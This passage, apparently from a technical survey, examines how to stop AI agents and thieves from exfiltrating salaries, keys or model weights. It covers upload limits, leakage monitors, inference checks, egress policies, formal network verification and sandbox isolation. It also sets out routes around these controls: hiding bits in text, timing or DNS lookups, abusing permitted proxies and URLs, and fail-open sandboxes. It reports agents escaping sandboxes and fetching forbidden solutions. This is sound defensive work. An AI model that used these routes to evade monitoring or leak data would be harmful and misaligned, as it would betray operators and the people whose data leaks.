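With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief needs 1,000 days to copy a one-terabyte model file, even if the thief has taken over every server and no legitimate traffic uses up the allowance. The same limit does not protect a short password. A gigabyte a day is about 11,600 bytes a second, so a thief can send out a 12-character password in about a millisecond and the whole salary table in well under a second. A limit low enough to protect the table would hardly let the assistant send an email.

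Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes enforcing an upload limit partly in hardware. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to exceed a certain rate, and several independently built meters would count the traffic. The author, who claims no security expertise, estimated about a 25% chance that the scheme would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. Gekker and colleagues want funding for verified upload limits, which would serve the same purpose as the Redwood scheme.

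The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to send out a lot of text. Redwood Research suggests keeping a weaker model both inside and outside the protected data centre. The strong model's answer would then cross the boundary as a short code for whatever the weaker model could not predict, perhaps 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) in an optimistic case. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) similarly argues that text generally compresses much better than model weights, so compression allows a tighter limit without cutting off customers. In its most restrictive design, the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

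Thieves can also compress the weights, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues makes stealing them practical. Shrinking the file to a tenth of its size would cut the 1,000 days to 100.

A volume limit protects secrets that are large, hard to compress and of little use to a thief who has only part of them, and only for as long as it delays the thief. Model weights fit this description fairly well. They also lose value as newer models appear. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. A customer database may be just as large, but the first gigabyte stolen could contain the records of thousands of people.

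### A leakage budget for each recipient

Metere's monitor is designed to limit hidden information instead of total traffic. Metere assumes that an attacker knows how the monitor works and controls what the agent tries to send and when, but hasn't compromised the software that runs the monitor.

All outgoing text passes through one monitor, which can rewrite it into a standard form to remove choices that could carry a signal. The monitor also estimates how many hidden bits each message could contain and deducts that number from the recipient's allowance. The allowance refills at a set rate, and when it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

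The monitor can also release messages at a fixed rate, though this slows replies. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity, while a fixed rate left no detectable capacity.

To measure the remaining capacity, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in outgoing text, images, audio or timing, along with programs to recover them. Metere then calculated the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits (the Shannon leakage). With every defence active, it was zero for 14 of the 15 programs. For the other, which uses images, the monitor only limits capacity, by default to three bits per image. In the default mode, which avoids changes that might damage legitimate messages, text capacity fell by 60.2% on average. Some channels stayed fully open in that mode, but the monitor flagged every attempt to use them.

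These measurements can't establish an upper limit on how much an attacker could send, because the attacker may use an encoder that wasn't tested. Capacity is the maximum over all possible ways of encoding a message, so testing 15 encoders shows only that the capacity is at least what the best of them achieved. The log₂ k bound covers every encoder, but it is often too high to be useful for free text.

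Metere says the monitor is designed to overestimate the number of hidden bits, but doesn't prove that it always does. A scanner would also find nothing in the 8:42 email. The tests can still expose weak defences, and other people can add their own encoders. Tests by outsiders would be especially valuable because Metere works at Enclawed, the company behind the software.

### Checking answers for stolen weights

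A thief who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers.

The model picks each token using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting number, the seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same model and seed and compare the results. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token, so the server accepts any token that such differences could plausibly explain. If it accepts n different tokens at some position, a thief who wants to avoid detection can convey at most log₂ n bits there. Adding up the limits for all positions gives the limit for the whole answer.

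Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a game in which the thief has to convey n random bits. If the checker accepts at most M answers, the accomplice can recover the right string for at most M of the 2ⁿ possibilities. For an answer of ℓ tokens, the checker accepts only answers whose probability under honest operation is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. There can be at most 2^(ℓτ) such answers, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The thief's advantage over blind guessing is therefore at most:

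*(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.*

The proof assumes that the thief can't control the seeds, change the logs, compromise the checking server, predict which answers it will check, or use side channels such as timing. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but that limit exceeds 100% at any threshold low enough to restrict the thief, so the actual rate has to be measured in tests.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 prompts. With the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to carry stolen data, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. Investigators could therefore face up to a hundred times as many false alarms as the main text's figure implies.

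The 200-fold slowdown combines a proved formula with measurements on ordinary prompts. It is good evidence about traffic like the test traffic, but it isn't a guarantee against a thief who chooses the prompts, because the checker may accept more tokens for some prompts than for those tested. The slowdown also depends on how consistently the servers run, since more variation lets a thief leak more data. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated one request 1,000 times with the same seed, a model hosted by OpenAI gave differing continuations at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own system.

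By itself, the check only detects theft, although an operator could hold back answers until they pass. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, checking about 460 messages at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. That may be soon enough to protect most of a model's weights, since stealing them takes a huge number of messages.

A salary can leak in a single message. If a free choice of token carries about 16 bits, 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits, so a 17-bit salary fits into a little over 200 tokens. The payroll assistant's leaks usually wouldn't require a tampered server. If a prompt injection causes the model to write a salary in an email, the email passes the check because the model did produce that text.

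## What network egress rules can say about data

A payroll assistant that can run shell commands needs some limit outside its own software. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists restrictions on outgoing connections among its mandatory measures. These restrictions can cover every program in the sandbox, including those the assistant starts, but they apply to connections rather than to the salary data that the operator's rule covers.

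### What a rule can check at each layer

An email sent through a web service crosses the network inside several protocol layers. A rule can refer only to the layers that the component checking the traffic can read.

The outermost layer holds a numerical address and a port, a number that indicates the kind of service (443 for encrypted web traffic). Firewalls have long checked both, but large services keep changing their addresses. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, cites these changes as one of the difficulties of keeping a list of permitted destinations up to date.

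In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) concludes that agents need rules about domain names instead. Software can enforce such a rule by watching name lookups and permitting connections to the addresses in the replies. Narasimha's example policy lets an agent reach one language model service, an internal gateway and the lookup service. It also allows lookups of any name, so an agent could still send out a salary by looking up a made-up name that contains it. For the payroll assistant, the list of allowed names would have to apply to lookups as well as connections.

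Most lists of host names grant standing permission, so any program the rule covers can connect to a listed host any number of times. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a stricter system that holds each connection before the first packet goes out, until a separate component approves or refuses it. Each approval works only once and expires at a deadline. In tests on one machine, this added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection. The approving component can read the host name, which usually appears unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection, and can enforce a budget for each agent.

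A proxy usually has to decrypt a request to check more than the host name. It ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and forwards it over a second connection. Rules can then refer to the path (the part of the web address after the host name) and the method, such as GET for fetching and POST for submitting. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* documents such rules for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. One example permits POST requests to `/repos/*/issues` on GitHub's API. OpenShell decrypts traffic only to destinations that the policy marks for inspection, and forwards other permitted connections without reading them.

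Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how an operator can write the egress rule as a short program. Its first example blocks every request except GET. This prevents most changes to other people's systems, but a GET request can still send out data, such as a salary, in its URL.

At the innermost layer, a rule can refer to the message itself. Gopalakrishna's system uses a small program in the operating system's kernel to copy the text as the agent passes it to its encryption library, so no proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The system holds each encrypted piece until a classifier has scored the text. In a demonstration, it let one harmless request through and blocked a second request, on the same connection, that carried data out. The classifier was only a placeholder, and even a better one could not tell whether "8:42" is a meeting time or part of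 a salary.

A rule that allows or blocks a whole host can be too coarse for the task. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on software tasks and needed to keep published solutions out of the sandbox. One audit found that agents had fetched the project's code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Blocking GitHub would not have been enough, because a package registry the agents needed also served later versions of the same projects. Zarov and colleagues therefore put rules denying those packages before the rule allowing the registry. Their policies are ordered lists that end by denying everything else, so the order of the rules matters, unlike in Cedar.

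### A policy for the payroll assistant

Suppose the assistant needs two outside services, the company's mail service and a public site with tax tables. In OpenShell's format, the network part of the policy could be:

```yaml
network_policies:
  mail:
    name: mail
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: /send }
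    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/mailer
  tax_tables:
    name: tax-tables
    endpoints:
      - host: tax.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

Each block specifies a destination and the program that may use it. "Read-only" permits the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenShell refuses any connection that matches neither block, except calls to the language model, which take a separate route with its own settings.

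To write the guarantee as a formula, let Req(b, h, p, m, u, d) be the boundary event in which program b sends a request with method m, path u and contents d to port p on host h. Let P be the set of combinations that the policy lists. Then:

*In every run, at every step, if the sandbox emits Req(b, h, p, m, u, d), then (b, h, p, m, u) ∈ P.*

The contents d appear in the event but not in the condition, so the policy limits where data can go but not which data can go there. If it permits a request with one text, it permits the same request with any other, whether that text is a thank-you note or the whole salary table. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* warns that anything in the agent's workspace could leave through any permitted destination.

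The policy doesn't restrict who receives the email. The recipient's address is part of d, so an email to the auditor and an email to a stranger are both POST requests to mail.example.com/send. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends filtering at both the network and the application level, because one messaging service can connect an agent to both harmless and malicious people. It found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

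P contains every path on the tax site, so the assistant could leak a salary by putting it in the address it requests. The operator can fix this by listing only the exact addresses of the tables, including any text after a question mark.

The policy is still useful for a proof because it leaves fewer routes out of the sandbox to analyse. If all traffic goes through the check, no program in the sandbox can upload a file to an unknown server, and a rule about data has to cover only the mail service, the tax site and the language model. The mail service can then enforce the address rule from earlier, because it can read the recipient.

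Operators also want to prevent an individual team or agent from widening P. In OpenAI's *Shell*, a tool that runs commands in a hosted container, an administrator sets the organisation's list of domains. A request can choose domains from that list, and it fails if it names any other. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proves similarly that an agent's own policy can only narrow the access to company records that the data's owner permits. In the simplest case, the owner permits the set O, the agent's policy permits A, and the software enforces their intersection, which can't contain anything outside O.

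### Keeping the data away from the exit

Rules about connections can guarantee that salaries do not leak if the operator puts them in a compartment with no route to the outside. A diagram of the system can show each component as a point, with an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can affect the second. If no path of arrows leads from the salary database to the outside world, the system satisfies noninterference.

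The proof compares two runs that differ only in the salary table and use the same random choices. Every component outside T starts in the same state in both runs. At each step, these components can be affected only by one another, because any component with an arrow from inside T is also in T. Since their states match, they send the same messages in both runs, and their states still match after the step. Outsiders therefore observe the same thing in both runs. The argument holds for any language model and any encoding.

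It assumes that the diagram contains every arrow. Even a program that only fetches data from the compartment needs an arrow leading out of the compartment, because the reply carries data. Shared folders and shared processors add arrows too, as in Lampson's examples. The operator also has to know where all the salary data is.

Narasimha proposes a compartment for reading untrusted material, in which a "reader" agent with no outside connections summarises logs for a separate "planner", which acts through a gateway. The reader can't send anything out directly, but its summary can affect the planner, which can affect the outside. The proof above therefore doesn't apply to whatever the reader has read. For payroll, the operator could put the database and the summing program in the compartment and allow one arrow out, for the total. The declassification condition then has to hold only for that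 arrow.

A compartment can also close during a run. Zarov and colleagues let setup software download what a task needs, then switch to a stricter network policy before the agent's first command. The switch finishes only when every earlier connection has closed. A payroll operator could make the same switch just before the assistant reads the salaries, which would enforce the reading rule even on programs the assistant writes. Closing the old connections is essential. In OpenShell, a connection that carries uninspected data can continue after the rules change, so salaries could still leave through it.

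### Secrets the agent can use but not read

Agents often need passwords and access keys only to identify themselves to other services, so they have no reason to read them. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found 12 access keys in a settings file in the agents' environment. The usual remedy is to give the sandbox a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, which the agent's program puts in its request. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key if that destination is allowed to receive it, and forwards the request. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes this arrangement for OpenAI's hosted containers, and Cloudflare and NVIDIA offer versions of it.

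This protects the key much better than a rule about destinations does. If nothing in the sandbox depends on the key's value, nothing the agent writes can depend on it either, so the agent can't leak the key even to an approved recipient. But the guarantee assumes that the key never comes back in a reply. OpenAI's example sends a key to a test site that returns the headers it receives, so the proxy would have to remove the key from that reply to keep it from the model. Ordinary environment variables don't get this protection. OpenAI notes that code written by the agent can read the ones an operator sets, and recommends a separate vault for secrets.

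The method also protects only the key, not the data it gives access to. An assistant that never learns the payroll database's password can still use it through the proxy to fetch every salary, and then email them all.

Millstone and colleagues apply the idea to the data itself, with a proxy that keeps protected records from reaching the agent. In their benchmark, a test fails as soon as protected data enters the model's context, even if the model never repeats it. For the auditor's email, such a proxy could return the total and withhold the individual salaries. It wouldn't work when a manager asks the assistant what a particular colleague earns, because the assistant has to read the salary to answer.

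### Labels and volume at the network check

If the salaries have to enter the sandbox, the network check can still take them into account when labels travel with the data. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose a function that runs every time one agent or service sends something to another:

*check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)*

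The egress rules would come from contextual integrity, which uses norms about who may share information with whom. They would allow a salary labelled "payroll" to go from the database to the assistant for a question about pay, but not from the assistant to a travel site. Tran and colleagues describe this as information-flow control with the network as the reference monitor.

The check works only if the labels are correct. If the agent attached them itself, a hijacked agent could mark the salary table "public". A trusted component beside the agent could instead record the label of everything it delivers to the agent and attach the combined label to everything the agent sends. As with FIDES, this is safe, but after one question about pay, every outgoing message would count as payroll data. Tran and colleagues have not tested their design.

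A network limit on the volume of outgoing data doesn't require the data to be labeled, but it works only if the secret is too large to send out quickly, such as the model weights in the scheme of Rinberg and colleagues.

### OpenAI's public-address rule

The remaining approach is to allow only requests whose text can't have been composed from the secret. In January 2026, OpenAI described such a rule for web pages and images that ChatGPT loads without asking the user.

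OpenAI first considered a list of trusted sites and judged it insufficient. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's server. A strict list also blocks much of the ordinary web, and OpenAI expected that people who saw frequent warnings would learn to click through them without reading.

OpenAI's software lets an agent load a web address automatically only if a crawler has already recorded that exact address. A record of another page on the same site is not enough. The crawler records public addresses, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If the address is not in the crawler's records, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the link with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to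 load it.

Let I be the set of recorded addresses and s the user's private data. The rule and its main assumption are then:

*In every run, at every step, if the agent emits Fetch(u) without the user's approval, then u ∈ I.*

*For all s and s′, I(s) = I(s′).*

The first line is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by looking up each address, including every address that a redirect leads to. The second line expresses the crawler's independence. If the crawler also recorded addresses that agents had asked for, an address containing a salary could enter I, and the rule would no longer protect that salary. OpenAI claims more cautiously that the principle makes private data in the address "much less likely".

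Together, the two lines prevent the agent from automatically loading an address that somebody has just made up to contain a user's salary. They don't guarantee noninterference, because the agent's choice among the recorded addresses can still reveal something about the salary, just as the choice between two public brochures can under explicit secrecy.

The log₂ k bound limits how much data each fetch can carry. If the set I contained a billion addresses, one fetch could carry at most log₂ 1,000,000,000 bits, or just under 30, plus whatever its timing revealed. That is more than the 17 bits of a salary but far less than the 12,000 bits that a freely written address can carry with 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 64. Five hundred salaries come to 8,500 bits, which would fit in one such address but would need at least 285 fetches under the rule. An outsider who can observe requests to only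 some of the recorded addresses learns less from each fetch.

OpenAI claims one guarantee in its announcement, that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the address itself. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the remaining leak in its accompanying technical paper. The article also suggests that an agent should never fetch the same address twice in a session. With k addresses and n fetches, this would reduce the number of possible sequences from kⁿ to k × (k − 1) × … × (k − n + 1). For ten addresses and ten fetches, the most the sequence could leak falls from about 33 bits to 22. For a billion addresses and ten fetches, it hardly changes.

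Anthropic's restriction on its own fetching tool depends on where the agent found an address, whereas OpenAI's depends on whether the address was already public. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic stopped the tool from following links it found in pages it had fetched after somebody showed that it could leak a user's name, home city and employer.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people with sensitive data, goes further than the public-address rule. The agent can browse only stored copies of pages, and OpenAI says that no live requests leave its network. The agent's choice of page therefore reveals nothing to the website's owner, provided that a user's request never causes OpenAI to fetch a fresh copy. Search results may be out of date or missing, and the setting disables ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research.

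Connected apps can still send data out in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents all exfiltration. It advises company workspace administrators to judge an app's write actions by who can see the result. Even with a trusted app, it considers a write high risk if an attacker might be able to see the result.

### The case for enforcing rules in the network

Tran and colleagues argue that the network is the natural place for all such controls, because an agent that an attacker can manipulate can't be relied on to block its own leaks. They propose that an agent start with no outside access. A trusted authority would then grant narrow permissions for each task, each specifying a destination, a type of data and a purpose. A component beside each agent would check every message, and the agent couldn't change the rules.

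This appears to conflict with the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design often summarised as "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues reply that the principle puts a function at the endpoints only when the endpoints alone can perform it completely and correctly. Here the endpoint is an untrusted agent, so they conclude that the function belongs outside it.

That reply is convincing against safeguards that rely on the language model's own judgement, such as instructions in a prompt. It is weaker against designs like CaMeL and LLMbda, which Tran and colleagues largely pass over. In those designs, ordinary software at the endpoint enforces the rules, and the model can't override it. That software can also record which tool produced a number and whether a salary influenced it, a history that can't be recovered from network traffic alone. Network checks are better for programs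 that the agent starts itself, because they cover those programs' connections even when nothing tracks the data inside the programs. Operators who can run both kinds of check would do well to do so.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of fixed network rules, which can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination "but not from oversharing with an approved one". In *Caging the Agents*, the approved destinations include Slack and Telegram for operations agents and GitHub for research agents, all services that carry messages or files for a great many people. In the instructions for its shell tool, OpenAI accordingly says to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive data, which excludes many of the services people most want agents to use.

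For cases that fixed rules can't decide, Tran and colleagues would add a component that judges whether a message suits its context, based on the task, the user's intent and the sensitivity of the data. It could let the agent send the auditor the salary total but not the full table, although both would go to the same address. But Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent gives this component. Its approval could therefore be wrong, and the only proved part of the guarantee would be that the salaries went to the auditor.

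## Proving that network rules hold and that all traffic meets them

To guarantee that data goes only to approved destinations, an operator has to show that the network configuration means what its author thinks it means and that every outgoing byte is checked against it. Either condition can fail alone. Suppose an operator wants the payroll assistant to reach only internal machines, whose addresses begin with 10, and writes the rule as 10.0.0.0/0. The number after the slash is how many leading bits of an address have to match, so /8 would cover only the internal network, but /0 covers the whole internet. Even if the rule is correct, a program in the sandbox may have a way out that avoids the firewall.

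### Asking a solver for a forbidden packet

Without sending any traffic, network verification tests whether the network's rules hold. It models each device as a function that takes a packet and returns the resulting packets and where each goes next. A firewall returns either the same packet or nothing, and a router uses the destination address to pick the next device. Chaining these functions gives the behaviour of the whole network.

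Suppose the assistant needs Python packages to process spreadsheets. Its sandbox S may connect only to a package proxy P, a company server that downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies. The filter on the sandbox's connection is then:

*f(p) = {(p, P)} if dst(p) = P and port(p) = 443; otherwise f(p) = ∅.*

Here dst(p) is the packet's destination, and the empty set means that the filter drops the packet. To check that S can't reach any other host directly, the operator gives a solver the opposite claim, that some packet p gets from S to a host h other than P:

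*(p, h) ∈ f(p) and h ≠ P.*

The first part requires h to be P, so nothing can satisfy both parts, and the solver finds no solution. As with the Cedar rules, this is a proof for every possible packet. If the filter had contained the "/0" mistake, the solver would have returned a packet that gets out.

Testing can't replace proof that all traffic meets the rules. Even a simplified packet header, with a protocol number, two addresses and two ports, has 104 bits, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers. Trying them all at a billion per second would take hundreds of trillions of years.

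*A Precise and Expressive Lattice-theoretical Framework for Efficient Network Verification* (2019) divides the methods into three generations. The first tools gave the whole question to a general-purpose solver, which was slow when it had to list every violation or consider many paths. In 2012 Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown published header space analysis. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) explains that this method ignores what the parts of a header mean and treats the header as a point in a space with one dimension per bit. A firewall rule covers a region of that space, and a tool can follow a whole region through the network at once to find which packets get from A to B. Third-generation tools first group together the headers that every router treats alike, then check each group once. For the filter f there are only two groups, the headers it passes and the headers it drops.

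Cloud providers now offer such checks to their customers. In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, Backes, Bayless and colleagues describe Tiros, which combines more than 240 rules about how Amazon's network components behave with a snapshot of one customer's machines, routes and firewall settings. On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. It also handled most artificial networks of 100,000 machines, but took almost an hour on one with 10,000 because that network had a vast number of distinct paths. The other solver finished that network in 81 seconds. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tiros to check new network designs for possible exfiltration paths before deploying them.

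Amazon's current Reachability Analyzer also uses a solver and a formal model. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, explains that when the analyzer finds no path, it looks for one that would open if certain settings changed. They meant this for repairing broken connections, but a payroll operator could also use it to see which settings keep the sandbox closed.

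All these proofs depend on an accurate and complete model of the network. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the tool considers only IPv4, the older of the two internet address systems, and doesn't support firewall rules that list domain names, which are the rules agents mostly need. Amazon's Network Access Analyzer instead searches for every path that fits a description. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) lists omissions that can cause both false alarms and missed paths. The tool ignores firewall rules, so it may report a path that a firewall blocks. It also leaves out very long paths, and paths through a customer's own machines if those machines change how packets travel. An empty list of findings therefore doesn't prove that no path exists.

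### A proxy that fetches on the sandbox's behalf

The salaries can still get out even though the proof about f is correct. The assistant can send the proxy P a request for a package at `https://attacker.example/84200`, as the rule allows. If P accepts arbitrary package addresses, it opens its own connection to the attacker's server and requests that address, and the salary appears in the server's log. No packet from S has reached the internet, because P copied the data into a new packet.

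InfoQ (2026) notes that coding agents make this familiar risk more serious because they can search for an unintended path through an approved service. The software development company GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist also gains that service's connections.

The simplest way to capture this is to add relays to the model. Tiros already has such a rule for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. One machine can tunnel to another if it can connect directly or through a chain of other machines. The same pattern works for the proxy:

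*canSend(X, Z) if canConnect(X, Z).*

*canSend(X, Z) if canSend(X, Y), Y is a relay, and canSend(Y, Z).*

If the operator marks P as a relay, the solver concludes that S can send data to the internet. That is correct here, but the rule would flag any relay with an internet connection. A proxy that serves only stored copies and downloads updates on a fixed schedule would not leak data this way, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a relay.

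A finer model records where data came from. Panda, Lahav and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths*, extended network verification to devices whose behaviour depends on earlier traffic, such as caches. One property they check is "data isolation", under which a host must not receive data from a certain server, even through a cache that fetched the data earlier. For the sandbox, the rule becomes:

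*If an outside host receives packet p, then origin(p) ≠ S.*

The model must now include the fact that when S requests a package the proxy P doesn't have, P sends its own request with S as the origin. The solver then finds a violation in two steps, a packet from S to P followed by a packet from P to attacker.example. If the operator restricts the proxy to stored copies and scheduled updates, its outgoing requests no longer depend on anything S sends, and the solver again finds no violation.

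Panda and colleagues tested data isolation on a model of a data centre with 1,000 machines, deleting firewall and cache rules at random. Their tool found every violation and raised no false alarms. With 100 groups of machines under different policies, each check took less than four minutes on average. No procedure can settle every question about networks whose devices have memory, so the researchers limited the properties their tool checks. They also identified conditions under which a proof about a small part of the network holds for all of it.

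Proofs about network rules assume that each device works as its model describes. A real proxy with a bug might fetch a package it should have refused, and the proof wouldn't apply to that proxy.

### Getting every connection to the check

The second claim, that every outgoing byte passes the check, is a case of complete mediation. A solver can also help check this claim for the routes between machines. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) describes how to exclude a firewall from the analysis and check whether a path remains. If one does, traffic can go around the firewall.

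Inside a machine, a program may need only a line of code to bypass the check. Some sandboxes use an environment variable to direct programs to a proxy, but programs can ignore the variable. Gopalakrishna tested this on a small cluster with a proxy that refused every request. The proxy blocked an agent's ordinary web request, but when the agent opened a direct connection, its data reached the forbidden service.

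There is also a gap between approving a connection and opening it. If the checker approves "a connection to mail.example.com", another program may use that approval a moment later for a different message. Gopalakrishna's Connection Escrow, from October 2026, ties each approval to one connection:

1. When a program in the sandbox tries to connect, a 98-instruction program in the operating system's kernel records the intended destination and the connection's unique number. It redirects the connection to an interceptor outside the sandbox before any packet leaves.
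2. The interceptor uses the kernel's records to identify which program and which agent made the attempt. It also computes a fingerprint of the program's file, so renaming the program doesn't disguise it.
3. The interceptor holds the first bytes that the agent sends and passes a description of the attempt to a separate verifier.
4. The verifier applies the policy and signs a verdict that is valid only for this connection, this destination and these first bytes.
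5. The interceptor opens the real connection if the verdict is an approval that has neither expired nor been used. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, it resets the connection, and a later approval has no effect.

The agent can't ask the verifier for an approval, because the system holds and refuses that connection as well. The central requirement is a safety property:

*If the interceptor opens connection c to destination d, it has received a valid approval for c and d before the deadline and has not used it before.*

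An induction like the one for the email gate could probably prove complete mediation for a model of the interceptor. Gopalakrishna instead argues from the code and supports the argument with 36 checks, all of which passed. They include forged, expired and reused approvals, connections from child processes, and renamed programs. When the verifier did not respond, the interceptor reset the connection after 1,001 milliseconds, against a deadline of 1,000. The checks are good evidence that the mechanism works against the attacks Gopalakrishna thought of, but they do not prove complete mediation.

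The median delay was 4.3 milliseconds per connection, which is small for an agent whose tool calls often take seconds. About half of that was spent on the exchange with the verifier, and only 0.024 milliseconds on applying the policy. With 16 agents sharing two processors, the median rose to about 32 milliseconds.

Some traffic still avoids the check. The kernel program covers only IPv4, so an operator has to block IPv6 by other means. Name lookups go out through the cluster's lookup server, so they remain a way to leak data. If a container starts before the kernel program is in place, its first connection may go out unchecked. Once the system has held and approved a connection, later data on it passes unchecked unless the operator also uses the content check.

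### Moving the checker out of the agent's reach

Connection Escrow trusts the kernel of the machine the agent runs on, so an agent that took over that kernel could switch off the check. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) treats such a takeover as a realistic threat, citing OpenAI's account of agents that escaped their sandboxes during training.

Their design, published in November 2026, runs the agent and the checker in two virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system, except for a region the two machines share to communicate. The agent's machine has no network or storage device it can use independently. It has one channel for connections and one for files, and both lead to the checker. The checker opens approved connections itself, so no other program can use the approval.

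Airlock also records each new encrypted web connection in a ledger that is kept outside the computer and accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The checker opens the connection only after the ledger has stored the record, so an agent that later takes over the checker too can't erase the evidence of earlier connections.

The trusted base still includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the checker's virtual machine, including a complete Linux kernel. This is far too much code to meet the usual requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse, but the agent can now attack that code only through a narrow interface.

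Abdollahi and colleagues argue for Airlock's security in prose, without a machine-checked proof. They tested its functions on an emulator and its speed on a development board that imitates the protection in software, because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. The results therefore show that the design can run ordinary agents, but not how well the hardware isolation withstands an attack. Airlock raised the average time on 12 kinds of task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or to 95.0 with the ledger.

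The guarantees do not cover misuse of permitted services. For example, if the policy allows the package proxy, Airlock will deliver the request for `attacker.example/84200` to the proxy and reliably record the connection. Some timing and covert channels also remain.

### When the check is not running

Sometimes the software that enforces network rules never starts. GitLab's agents perform programming jobs, called flows, in a sandbox with a list of permitted domains. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the flow by default runs without it, which GitLab calls "graceful fallback". The network policy then doesn't apply, so the flow can contact any destination that the underlying machine can reach. The job log shows a warning, but the flow may otherwise finish normally.

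Whether this behaviour breaks the specification depends on a few words. An operator might write either of these rules:

*At every step when the sandbox is active, if the flow sends a request to host h, then h is on the allowlist.*

*At every step, if the flow sends a request to host h, then h is on the allowlist.*

A flow that runs without the sandbox satisfies the first rule whatever it sends, because that rule applies only when the sandbox is active. It breaks the second rule as soon as it contacts an unlisted host. Even a correct proof of the first rule would therefore not rule out the flow that leaked the salaries.

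To satisfy the second rule, the system has to fail closed, meaning it refuses to run the agent, or blocks its traffic, when the check is unavailable. GitLab 19.6 has a setting for this, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail in that case. But the setting only checks that the job has a command called `srt`, the name of the sandbox program. A project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. The setup script also runs outside the sandbox and, GitLab warns, has access to the login tokens of the user who started the flow.

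GitLab also suggests restricting outgoing traffic on the machine or cluster that runs the jobs, for example with a firewall. This is a stronger safeguard because it still applies if the sandbox doesn't start, provided the job can't change the firewall.

The drawback of failing closed is that a fault in the sandbox stops the work. GitLab's default keeps flows running, which may be sensible for a job with no access to anything private but makes much less sense for an assistant that can read the salary table.

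A fallback can also weaken a check without removing it. Connection Escrow fails closed when its verifier stops responding. But on a computer that can't load the kernel program, it can use an older firewall mechanism that doesn't restrict UDP, the type of traffic that carries most name lookups. Three of the 36 checks don't apply to that version. An operator who relies on UDP being restricted has to specify that the agent may run only with the kernel program loaded.

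Panda and colleagues include device failures in the model. They specify whether each device drops all packets or forwards them unchanged when it fails, and the solver can make a device fail at any point in a run. If the sandbox's filter forwards packets when it fails, the solver finds the leak in two steps, in which the filter fails and S then sends a packet to the internet.

Backup equipment needs the same analysis. Panda and colleagues cite a study of more than ten data centres in which misconfiguration made backup devices ineffective about a third of the time. In one of their own tests, they changed the routes so that some traffic would miss the backup inspection device if the main one failed. Their tool found every such error, although the network would have behaved correctly until the first failure.

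## How data can leave although the property was proved

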